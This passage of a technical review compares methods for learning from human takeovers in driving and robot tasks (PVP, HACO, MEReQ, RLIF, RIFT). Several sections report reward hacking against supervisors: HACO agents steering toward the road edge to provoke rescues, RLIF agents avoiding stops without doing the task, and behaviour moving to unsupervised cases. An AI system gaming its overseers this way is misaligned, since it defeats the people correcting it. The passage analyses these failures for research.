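Peng and colleagues also added the environment's reward to PVP. The share of successful drives fell from 86 to 76 percent in one simulator and from 73 to 47 percent in another. They suggest that the reward may not match human preferences, but its scale could equally be the cause. The reward is one point per metre, plus smaller terms, and a car at 36 kilometres per hour covers a metre in each 0.1-second step. A single step can therefore earn as much as the highest label. Scaling the reward down until returns stay below 1 would show which explanation is right.

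### HACO and the incentive to be rescued

PVP grew out of HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), which *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced for the same kind of takeover. HACO's loss for the two actions is $Q(s,a^n) - Q(s,a^h)$, which can decrease without limit as the values move apart. PVP's loss expands to twice this difference plus a constant and the squares of both values, and the squared terms keep the values from growing indefinitely.

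This matters most when people give extreme commands. According to Peng and colleagues, people using a gamepad tend to push the stick to its limits, and under HACO the values of such actions keep growing. In their comparison, HACO agents trained with a gamepad never reached the destination, while PVP agents reached it in 92 percent of drives.

HACO also has to keep the agent from provoking takeovers. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the method that does this, the car drove straight at the edge of the road, because a person always stepped in during training and the human's actions had high values. So an agent without a reward function can still learn to exploit the person supervising it.

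Their solution is a separate critic that predicts the cost of future interventions, which the agent tries to keep low. The cost is

$$C = 1 - \cos(a^n, a^h)$$

where the cosine compares the directions of the two actions, each consisting of steering and acceleration. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only to the first step of a takeover. A constant cost of 1 worked much worse, and the car learned to stay where it started. Li and colleagues attribute this to late reactions. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be doing the right thing, and a constant cost penalizes it anyway.

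PVP has no such critic. It relies on the label of −1 to make the agent stop choosing the actions that trigger takeovers.

### Experiments with human drivers

Peng and colleagues used real people in all their takeover experiments. They recruited five college students with driving licences, who practised until they had at least ten successful episodes. The tasks were driving in the simulators MetaDrive and CARLA and the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and navigating between two rooms in a simple grid world.

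Training took about an hour in MetaDrive with a gamepad, less than 30 minutes in CARLA, and 16 minutes in Grand Theft Auto, where the person drove for only 1,200 of 20,000 steps. TD3, which learned from reward alone, needed 300,000 steps to do about as well in Grand Theft Auto and never solved the CARLA task.

The most detailed results are for MetaDrive with a keyboard. Its 50 test scenes differ from the training scenes, and nobody intervenes during the tests.

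| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| PVP with reward | 40,000 | 12,800 | 30 | 0.77 | 76% |
| PVP without the Bellman loss | 40,500 | 13,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 22% |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
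| TD3 (reward only) | 1,000,000 | none | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |

The Bellman loss matters even without a reward, since removing it cut the success rate from 86 to 22 percent. In CARLA, the success rate also fell by more than half when Peng and colleagues discarded the agent's own transitions, or when they stopped drawing equal numbers of examples from human and agent driving.

PVP was safer than TD3 only during training. TD3 had about 23 times as many training crashes as the supervised PVP agent, because a person prevented crashes under PVP and because PVP's training was much shorter. When driving on its own, the PVP agent crashed about twice as often per drive as TD3. Agents trained with a gamepad or a steering wheel did worse, at 1.31 and 1.54 crashes per drive respectively. TD3's reward included a penalty for crashing, whereas a PVP agent learns about collisions only indirectly, from a person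 who usually prevents them.

The comparison between methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because many of the takeover experiments ran only once and Peng and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint. HACO's results also differ widely between papers. In its own paper, HACO reached the destination in 83 percent of MetaDrive drives after 30,000 steps, with a human using a steering wheel for about 8,300 of them. In the PVP paper, it reached the destination in 36 percent of drives after 40,000 steps, also with a wheel. Different drivers may account for some of that gap.

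### What the successors changed

Later work from the same group also learns without a reward. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) moved the approach from simulation to two real robots, which learned from scratch to navigate safely and to follow a person within 15 minutes. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives the agent a rule for when to hand over control, so a person doesn't have to watch constantly.

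A third successor abandons fixed values altogether. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, train the policy directly, without a Q-function. Every second, the program predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the person sees a collision coming and takes over, the program assumes that their action would also be better than the agent's in the next four predicted states. For each of these it applies the loss

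$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^h \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a^n \mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability (for continuous actions, the density) that the policy gives an action, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Like the margin loss, this depends only on how the two actions compare. A behavior-cloning term on the person's actual actions keeps the policy close to what they did.

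After 10,000 training steps with real drivers in MetaDrive, this method reached the destination in 76 percent of test drives, compared with 46 percent for PVP and 11 percent for HACO. Training took 12 minutes, and the person drove for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for PVP. Looking more than four or five states ahead eventually made the results worse, because a person's current action is a poor guide to what they would do later. A mistaken correction presumably spreads to the predicted states just as a good one does. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best action, and list this as a limitation.

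### What is lost without a reward

The traffic agents described earlier blocked a ramp to raise the average speed. A PVP agent cannot learn to do this for the same reason, because its training uses no such reward. If the reward is biased and the person is reliable, dropping the reward removes the cause of the problem.

The agent learns any bias the person has. In HACO, for example, drivers who took over usually slowed the car down to keep it safe. The trained agents generally drove slowly and often yielded at intersections, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A reward for speed might have offset this habit, but HACO did not use one.

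Noise in the corrections is less of a problem than a consistent mistake. Suppose seven takeovers in ten favor braking in some state and three favor keeping speed. The squared loss averages the labels, so braking gets 0.4 and keeping speed gets −0.4, and the car still brakes. But if the drivers brake in all ten takeovers when they should change lanes, braking gets the full value of 1.

PVP also treats every step without a takeover as one the person accepts, so a mistake they overlook counts as approved. Even a crash doesn't correct this, because the reward is zero whether a drive ends at the destination or in a collision.

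Peng and colleagues quantify some of these errors. They show that the discounted number of unwanted actions during training is at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate at which the person overlooks an unwanted action, $\epsilon$ the rate at which their own actions are unwanted, and $\psi$ the share of steps they control. With rates of 1 percent and 5 percent, control of 30 percent of steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 2.5 out of a possible 100. But it covers only supervised driving, and "unwanted" means contrary to the person's own intention. A driver who sees nothing wrong with tailgating could tailgate all day without adding to the count.

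How serious this is depends on how good people's corrections are. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot arm and found that their corrections were often suboptimal. Peng and colleagues note that bad demonstrations damage PVP's learning. They propose writing a simple cost function for the environment and using it to penalize such demonstrations, which would mean designing part of a reward after all.

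## MEReQ: inferring what the existing reward left out

PVP discards a flawed reward, while *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keeps it and uses a person's takeovers to estimate what is missing. It starts from a policy that already performs a task reasonably well. The corrections change the reward, and the agent's values follow from the reward, so corrections and reward no longer compete inside one loss.

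The assumption behind the method is

$$r_{\text{expert}} = r + \theta_R^{\top} f_R$$

Here $r$ is the reward behind the prior policy, and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is the reward the person acts on. The last term, the residual reward $r_R$, is a weighted sum of features $f_R$ (measurable quantities such as speed) with unknown weights $\theta_R$. A residual can add a missing penalty or correct a wrong weight. The designer has to choose the features in advance. MEReQ works without access to $r$, but it assumes that the prior policy is optimal for $r$.

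### Residual Q-learning

*Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for adding a residual to an unknown reward. The method is meant for cases such as a driving policy that was trained by imitation and should now also keep to the right. Such a policy has no explicit reward to add a term to.

Their solution relies on maximum-entropy policies, which choose better actions more often but not always:

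$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. With $\alpha = 1$, a car that values closing in on a truck at 5.0 and easing off at 3.6 closes in about 80 percent of the time. It would do the same with values of 105.0 and 103.6. The probabilities therefore reveal the gaps between Q-values but not their level:

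$$\alpha \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)$$

$V(s)$ is the soft value of the state, a smoothed version of the maximum over actions.

The new task has the combined reward $\omega r + r_R$, where $\omega$ is the weight of the old reward (1 in MEReQ). Its Q-function $\hat Q$ and the old one each satisfy a soft Bellman equation:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \omega r + r_R + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\hat V(s')], \qquad Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

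Now define the residual Q-function as $Q_R = \hat Q - \omega Q$. Subtracting $\omega$ times the second equation from the first removes the unknown reward:

$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat V(s') - \omega V(s')\big]$$

The old value $V(s')$ is still there. But $\hat Q$ equals $Q_R + \omega Q$, which is $Q_R + \omega\alpha\log\pi + \omega V$. Since $V(s')$ is the same for every action in $s'$, it comes out of the logarithm in $\hat V(s')$ as $\omega V(s')$ and cancels. What remains is the residual soft Bellman equation:

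$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\hat\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\hat\alpha}\big(Q_R(s',a') + \omega\alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the temperature of the new policy. The right-hand side contains the residual reward and the prior policy's action probabilities, but neither its reward nor its values. The new policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponential inside the sum. The prior's temperature may also be unknown, but it appears only in the product $\omega\alpha$, which Li, Tang and colleagues treat as one number to tune.

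Suppose the car is at the last decision of a drive, all the temperatures and $\omega$ are 1, and the residual reward is −2 for closing in and 0 for easing off. Closing in gets a weight of 0.8 × e⁻² ≈ 0.108 and easing off gets 0.2, so the car now eases off 65 percent of the time. For the decision a second earlier, the residual value of staying behind the truck is 0.99 × log(0.308) ≈ −1.17. The effect of a correction on earlier decisions therefore follows from the size of the penalty, whereas with the margin loss it depended on the arbitrary size of the margin.

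The residual still has to outweigh the prior. Easing off becomes more likely than closing in only if its residual Q-value is higher by more than log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If the prior gave closing in a probability of 99.9 percent, the difference would have to exceed 6.9. No finite residual could restore an action to which the prior gives zero probability.

MEReQ infers its residual from the actions people take while they are in control. Li, Tang and colleagues specified the residual themselves, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) derives one from stop signals.

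### From takeovers to reward weights

Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. The maximum-entropy version assumes that each extra point of total reward makes a person about 2.7 times as likely to follow a given course, other things being equal. MEReQ looks for the residual weights that make the observed takeovers most likely. If the person took over $n$ times, and $\xi_k^e$ is what happened during takeover $k$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

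$$\nabla_{\theta_R} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_R(\xi_k^{e}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[f_R(\xi_k)\big]$$

The first sum adds up the features over the steps the person drove. The second is the total that the policy for the current reward is expected to produce over equally long stretches. If the person's total for a feature is lower than the policy's, that feature's weight goes down. The unknown reward $r$ affects this calculation only through the policy.

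The whole procedure has an outer loop, which needs the person, and an inner loop, which needs only a simulator:

1. All residual weights start at zero, so the first policy is the prior policy.
2. The agent acts under supervision, and the program splits the recording into human and agent segments.
3. If the share of steps under human control, the intervention rate, is below a threshold $\delta$, training stops.
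4. Otherwise the policy runs in the simulator. MEReQ takes its average feature values per step, scales them to the number of human steps and computes the gradient.
5. It adjusts the weights, updates the policy by residual Q-learning, and repeats step 4 until the gradient is small. Then it returns to step 2.

The simulator runs cause delays between rounds of supervision, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) avoids retraining the policy by planning with a learned model of the environment while the agent acts. With a model trained on 2,000 steps, it achieved rewards in three simulated locomotion tasks comparable to those of a residual Q-learning method trained for 4 million steps. But this addresses only how the policy is updated, not how the weights are inferred.

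### A missing penalty for closeness

Suppose the prior policy comes from a reward for speed alone. The designer chooses two features, speed and closeness. Speed rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and closeness rises from 0 at a gap of 40 metres or more to 1 at no gap. In the first round, the person drives for 40 steps.

| Feature | Person's average | Policy's average | Gradient (difference × 40) |
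|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.70 | 0.80 | −4 |
| Closeness | 0.25 | 0.45 | −8 |

With a step size of 0.05, the weights become −0.2 for speed and −0.4 for closeness. The closeness weight supplies the penalty the existing reward lacked, while the negative speed weight is a side effect, because a car has to slow down to open a gap. As the closeness penalty grows, the car stays farther back and its average speed falls. If that average falls below 0.70, the gradient for speed turns positive and the speed weight rises again. If the person cares only about closeness, the speed weight should end up near zero with enough data, but 40 steps may not be enough to separate the effects of speed and closeness.

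The updates continue until the averages match, so a stronger preference for speed in the prior reward leads to a larger closeness penalty. In the two-action example, where the imitation weight was fixed, a stronger preference for speed could outweigh it. When the person's preferences conflict with the prior reward on something the features measure, the person's preferences prevail.

### Pseudo-expert samples

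This comparison can be misleading because people take over at bad moments, while the policy's averages cover whole drives. Suppose traffic is light, so the policy's average closeness is only 0.15. The person takes over just behind a truck and gradually opens the gap, with an average closeness of 0.25. The gradient is then 40 × (0.25 − 0.15) = +4, and MEReQ would start to reward closeness.

MEReQ can correct this with pseudo-expert samples, which are the agent's own steps counted as if the person had performed them. It leaves out the last fraction $\kappa$ of each uninterrupted stretch. If $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the agent drove for 160 steps, 144 of them count as approved. With an average closeness of 0.05 on those steps, the expert total is 40 × 0.25 + 144 × 0.05 = 17.2. The policy's expected total over 184 steps is 27.6, so the gradient is −10.4, which has the right sign. Chen and colleagues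 also use these samples to steady the gradient, which becomes unstable as takeovers become rare and the few human steps vary more.

Using these samples means assuming that the person watches constantly, would have stepped in at anything unacceptable, and takes over soon after the agent goes wrong. If the driver in the example reacts late, the 16 steps that should have been excluded, with an average closeness of 0.6, end up in the approved set, and the gradient shrinks from −10.4 to −3.2. A fixed fraction is also an odd way to allow for reaction time. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a stretch of 100 steps loses its last ten and a stretch of ten loses only one, although the person reacts no faster in the second case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is a heuristic.

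### Experiments with simulated experts and people

Four tasks used a simulated expert. For each, Chen and colleagues wrote a prior reward and a residual reward, trained the prior policy on the prior reward and the expert on the sum of the two, and wrote a rule for when the expert takes over. On a three-lane highway, the prior reward was 0.4 × speed − 0.5 × collision, and the expert's reward added 0.5 × right lane. The expert took over when the agent's choice differed strongly from the expert's action probabilities for two steps in a row, and kept control for at least four steps. In the other three tasks, a robot arm had to push a wine bottle near its base, press harder while erasing a whiteboard, or grasp a pillow by its center.

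In three tasks, a person made the corrections, using a keyboard for the highway car and a six-axis controller for a real robot arm. The highway operator was told to keep to the right lane where possible.

The paper compares MEReQ with five alternatives. MEReQ-NP leaves out the pseudo-expert samples. MaxEnt-FT starts from the prior policy but infers the entire reward, and MaxEnt does the same from a random policy. HG-DAgger-FT and IWR-FT first clone the prior policy, then imitate the takeovers, with IWR-FT giving the human samples extra weight. The table shows how many steps of expert control each method needed to reduce the intervention rate to 5 percent, averaged over eight runs for simulated experts and three for people.

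| Task | MEReQ | MEReQ-NP | MaxEnt-FT | MaxEnt | HG-DAgger-FT | IWR-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated | 1,819 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 | 1,871 | 2,284 |
| Bottle, simulated | 1,707 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 | 2,519 | 3,554 |
| Erasing, simulated | 925 | 989 | 1,899 | 8,627 | 1,268 | 4,236 |
| Pillow, simulated | 2,848 | 3,086 | 3,188 | 4,992 | 7,699 | 9,645 |
| Highway, person | 654 | – | 1,270 | 2,482 | 864 | 927 |
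| Bottle, person | 423 | – | 564 | 879 | 450 | 524 |
| Pillow, person | 149 | – | 234 | 376 | 456 | 497 |

MEReQ has the lowest average number of samples in every row. Some of its leads are well within the uncertainty, such as those over HG-DAgger-FT on the simulated highway and in bottle pushing with a person. Its clearest advantage over imitation is in pillow grasping. At a looser threshold of 15 percent, IWR-FT averaged fewer samples than MEReQ in simulated bottle pushing (1,290 against 1,604).

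The comparison with the other maximum-entropy methods is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper's appendices contain two sets of sample counts for the simulated highway and bottle tasks. In the set not used in the table, MEReQ needed 2,252 and 2,342 samples, while the counts for MEReQ-NP, MaxEnt and MaxEnt-FT are the same in both sets. A change in procedure may explain the difference, as Chen and colleagues mention that they let MEReQ use the takeovers from all rounds, like the imitation methods. If the other three maximum-entropy methods used only the latest takeovers, some of MEReQ's lead over them comes from reusing data. At 2,252 samples, MEReQ would also fall behind HG-DAgger-FT on the simulated highway.

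Chen and colleagues also scored the bottle-pushing policies with the expert's own reward function, once each policy's intervention rate was 10 percent or lower. The expert averaged −116 per trial. MEReQ came closest at −141, followed by HG-DAgger-FT at −158, and the other methods ranged from −185 to −231. Policies that had all met the same threshold differed by as much as 90 points, so the intervention rate alone is a poor guide to how much reward a policy earns.

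All of these experiments test a biased reward with a reliable corrector. The simulated expert was right by definition, and the takeover rule for bottle pushing depended on the tool's height above the table, the quantity missing from the prior reward. Only one operator supervised each human task, which Chen and colleagues list as a possible source of bias. In the highway task, the operator's screen displayed the basic and residual reward of the current state. In every task whose reward the paper spells out, the missing consideration was among the features.

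### When the features or the person are wrong

Suppose a person slows down wherever cars are merging, but the designer has provided only speed and closeness as features. The average speed is 0.50 during the takeovers and 0.80 under the policy, while closeness is the same for both. The gradient for speed is −12, so MEReQ learns a general penalty on speed. The car drives more slowly on the open road, and perhaps still too fast past the ramp. Pseudo-expert samples reduce this error but don't remove it. If 144 approved steps have an average speed of 0.80, the expert average rises to 0.73, and the car still slows down slightly everywhere.

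The person may then keep taking over, to slow the car at ramps and to speed it up elsewhere. An intervention rate that doesn't fall is therefore a useful warning that a feature is missing. But if merging traffic is rare, the rate may drop below 5 percent anyway, and training would stop with the wrong reward.

Random mistakes by the person largely average out in the feature totals, but a consistent one shifts them. For example, a driver who leaves 40 metres where 25 would be safe teaches the car a closeness penalty that is too large. If the prior reward already had the right closeness penalty, these corrections make the reward worse, because MEReQ treats every disagreement as something the reward left out. It has no counterpart to the Q-filter, so it can't use the prior reward to reject a correction.

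The prior policy can cause a similar error. If it tailgates because it wasn't trained enough, the person is correcting a lack of skill, but MEReQ treats the correction as a preference. Ordinary imitation would copy the correction without inferring why the car was too close.

### The reach of a residual and of a label

A corrective label affects other states only if the network generalizes from it, whereas a residual weight changes the reward in every state where its feature is not zero. So a few takeovers behind trucks can also teach a car to keep its distance from vans, motorcycles, and vehicles nobody has seen it approach. This is a large part of why a few hundred human steps can be enough.

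Applying the same weight everywhere can also do harm. Suppose the takeovers were justified and led to a closeness weight of −2. In a traffic jam, with a gap of 8 metres, closeness is 0.8 and the car loses 1.6 points every second, with no reward for speed to offset this. It may leave the highway to avoid the jam, or stop and let a 40-metre gap open ahead. No one corrected the car in a jam, and a label given behind a fast-moving truck would probably have had little effect on how it behaves in a jam. If people now take over in traffic jams, they push the same weight the other way, and it ends up too weak behind trucks or too strong in jams. A feature that combines closeness with speed could separate the two cases, but someone has to think of adding it.

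A residual reward is easier to check than labels a network has been trained on, because it consists of a few weights on named quantities. A designer who finds a large penalty on speed can ask the driver whether speed was the reason for taking over.

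## RLIF and RIFT: treating an intervention as a penalty

PVP and MEReQ both learn from what a person does after taking over. The takeover itself also shows that the person disliked something, even if they then drive badly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds its reward from the takeover alone.

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses no task reward and gives the last step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0. The person may drive for a few steps after taking over, and those steps go into the training data, but no loss term makes the agent imitate them. An off-policy actor-critic algorithm maximizes the total reward, so the Q-function estimates the negative of the discounted number of future takeovers. If the car keeps its speed behind a truck and the driver takes over at once, that action is worth −1. If the takeover comes ten steps later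 and no action in between could have prevented it, the original action is worth about −0.90.

Luo and colleagues argue that it is often easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a poor example to imitate, but the timing is still informative. Ideally, the car would learn to avoid such situations, but that depends on drivers also objecting to the driving that leads up to them. If drivers never object to hard braking, a car that always brakes hard at the last moment also receives the maximum reward of 0.

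### RLIF's guarantee and what it assumes

The method needs a link between takeovers and bad actions. Luo and colleagues model it as

$$P(\text{intervention} \mid s) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^{\text{exp}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a) + \delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the agent's action and $a^{\text{exp}}$ the one the person would take. The person compares the two using a reference Q-function, and usually takes over if their own action is better by more than $\delta$. The model thus separates judging from driving: a person may drive badly and still recognize bad driving. In the simulations, $\beta$ was typically 0.95. At that value, a flawless 40-step drive would still have two unnecessary takeovers on average.

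The guarantee bounds how far the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ falls short of the best one, measured by the true reward:

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\big(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\big) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^*$, $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^{\text{exp}}$ are the expected returns of the best policy, the reference policy behind the person's judgment and the person's own driving. The learned policy acts differently from the reference policy in some share of states and differently from the person in some share, and $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two. Suppose the three returns are 90, 88 and 50, with $\delta = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The learned policy's expected return is then at most 2 + 5 = 7 points below the best policy's. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses the person's return but not the reference policy's, and comes to 40 + 5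 = 45 points.

The proof assumes that $\beta$ exceeds one half and that neither the person's own policy nor the reference policy would trigger any takeovers except random ones. It also assumes that the person checks every state against the true task. The guarantee therefore covers noise in the timing of takeovers, but not a kind of mistake the person never notices.

### What RLIF achieved

The simulated tasks included turning a pen with a robotic hand and controlling two walking robots. The table shows success rates for the pen task and normalized scores for the others, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. HG-DAgger's simulated expert took over when its action differed enough from the agent's.

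| Task | Level of intervening expert | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker2d | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

RLIF did well even when the intervening expert was bad at the task, and the expert's skill mattered less than its judgment about when to intervene. On Walker2d, an agent trained with a level 20 expert and a good reference Q-function scored 102.9, while one trained with a level 110 expert and a poor reference Q-function scored 78.9, though scores varied widely between runs.

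The result with random takeovers on Hopper is odd because random takeovers contain no information about the task, but the starting data may explain it. The agents began with 50 recordings from an expert dataset (ten on Walker2d), all with a reward of 0. Random takeovers add penalties only to newer data, which makes the recorded behavior look better. The other methods had the same recordings, so the comparison is fair, but RLIF did not reach expert level from a poor expert's takeovers alone.

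Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 trials. It also unfolded a cloth in 95 percent of trials. Teegavarapu and colleagues later found that people intervene when progress stalls rather than in response to single bad actions. In their study, RLIF failed to learn within the interaction budget when four participants supervised it on two simulated tasks.

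### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

A car parked on the shoulder never tailgates. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent danger, parking earns the highest possible reward under RLIF. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, study this problem with emergency stops, which end the episode. (The revised version has the title *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*.)

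One of their test environments is Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a landing area. They plotted flights by an expert policy and wrote rules that stopped the lander when it entered regions the expert never visited. One rule covered vertical speed, and others covered only horizontal quantities. The RLIF agents learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground. Repeated runs produced quite different flights because the stops left so much of the behavior unspecified. In Half Cheetah, where a robot has to run, an RLIF agent bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

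The geometric explanation starts from the state-action visitation frequencies of a policy $\pi$:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

This is the share of its time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step counts for 1 percent of the total and the hundredth for about 0.37 percent. The shares add up to 1. Each policy produces one set of shares, and those shares determine the policy in every state it visits.

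Only some lists are achievable. For example, a car that spends half its time behind trucks must also spend time approaching them. These restrictions are linear equations because, after adjusting for the start and the discount, the agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it. The achievable lists therefore form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, usually in many dimensions.

If the supervisor stops action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of stops is

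$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\,\mu^\pi(s,a)$$

This is linear in $\mu$ too. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum on a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a side or the whole polytope. Avoiding interventions therefore restricts the policy to this face but does not determine where on the face it should be.

Suppose a drive consists of one decision, in which a car behind a truck can close in, keep its distance or pull onto the shoulder. The shares of the three actions add up to 1, so the achievable lists of shares form a triangle. If the supervisor stops the car only for closing in, the face is the edge where closing in has a share of zero. RLIF rates every point on that edge as equally good, from always keeping a distance to always pulling over. If the supervisor also stops the car for pulling over, the face is just the corner where the car always keeps its distance.

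The smaller the face, the more informative the interventions are. The number of stops is a poor measure of this. If a supervisor stops the car at random half the time, whatever it does, there are many stops, but every policy has the same stop rate, so the face is the whole triangle. Informative interventions can also be wrong. If the supervisor stops everything except pulling over, the face shrinks to a single corner that represents the wrong policy.

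### The prior policy settles the rest

RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning) chooses a point on the face by staying close to a prior policy $\pi_0$, which may come from imitation, simulation or hand-written rules. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{KL}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the prior. Setting $\omega = 0$ gives RLIF's objective. Pronovost and colleagues prove that residual Q-learning, which MEReQ also uses, solves this problem if the residual reward is $-\phi$ and the temperature equals $\omega$.

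For a single decision, the solution multiplies the prior's probability of each action by $e^{-\phi/\omega}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the prior assigns a probability of 80 percent to closing in, 15 percent to keeping its distance and 5 percent to pulling over, and the supervisor always stops the car when it closes in.

| $\omega$ | Close in | Keep distance | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|
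| Prior policy | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 73% | 24% |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 75% | 25% |

As the weight $\omega$ on the prior shrinks toward zero, the probability of closing in goes to zero, but keeping a distance stays three times as likely as pulling over, as it was under the prior. When $\omega$ is exactly zero, this preference is gone, and always pulling over is as good as anything else.

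Theorem 1 of the revised paper states the general result. If $F$ is the face with the fewest interventions, then as $\omega$ approaches 0 the solution approaches

$$\arg\max_{\pi:\;\mu^\pi \in F}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\log \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t) + \mathcal{H}[\pi(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

Among the behaviors with the fewest interventions, RIFT picks the one that maximizes the log-probability of its actions under the prior policy plus an entropy term $\mathcal{H}$, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. The entropy term is why the car still pulls over a quarter of the time. Without it, the car would always keep its distance, the most probable remaining action. The two terms sum to the negative of the divergence from the prior, so under the theorem RIFT minimizes interventions first and that divergence second.

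### A constraint in place of a weight

In this limit, the log-probability of the prior's actions serves as the proxy reward, and the interventions act as a constraint. In a weighted sum such as DQfD's, either signal can outweigh the other, depending on the weight and the scale of the rewards. Under the constraint, the policy never takes an action that leads to a stop, however probable that action is under the prior, as long as the prior gives some probability to an alternative. If the prior had the car close in 99.9 percent of the time and keep its distance otherwise, the resulting policy would close in only about 4 percent of the time at $\omega = 0.1$, and never in the limit.

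If both signals are biased, the human's interventions override the prior, which determines the choice only among behaviors nobody objects to. This is the right division if people intervene only where the prior is wrong and notice all of its serious errors. But a mistaken intervention carries the same penalty as a justified one. If the supervisor stops every overtaking maneuver out of nervousness, the car learns not to overtake, even if it used to do so well.

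In the experiments, the constraint was softer than this. Training with the prior's original action distribution was unstable, so Pronovost and colleagues replaced it with a narrow normal distribution around the prior's preferred action. With their usual $\omega$ of 0.001, the penalty for departing from the prior is 0.2 times the squared distance between the chosen action and the preferred one. The lander's controls range from −1 to 1, so moving one of them by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.05 per step, and twenty such steps add up to the penalty for one stop, ignoring discounting. Even this small $\omega$ can therefore create a real trade-off between staying close to the prior and avoiding stops.

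### A biased prior where nobody intervenes

Suppose the prior also closes in on vans 80 percent of the time, and the supervisor never stops the car there. Nothing the car does behind a van leads to a stop, so the best policy in that state copies the prior exactly. MEReQ would have changed a closeness weight that applies to every vehicle, but RIFT has no features through which to generalize. In practice, a neural network may still transfer some of the penalty from trucks to vans.

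Tailgating vans can even become more common. Suppose the car first picks a lane, and under the prior it ends up behind a truck in half of its drives and behind a van in the other half. In a simple case like this, without discounting or chance events in the environment, RIFT's limit behaves like the prior with every drive that led to a stop discarded. Of 100 drives, 50 end up behind a truck, and 40 of those lead to a stop. That leaves 60 drives, 50 of them behind a van, and the car tailgates in 40 of those 50. The share of drives in which it tailgates a van therefore rises from 40 to 67 percent. Total tailgating falls from 80 to 67 percent, but all of it is now behind vans, where no one supervises.

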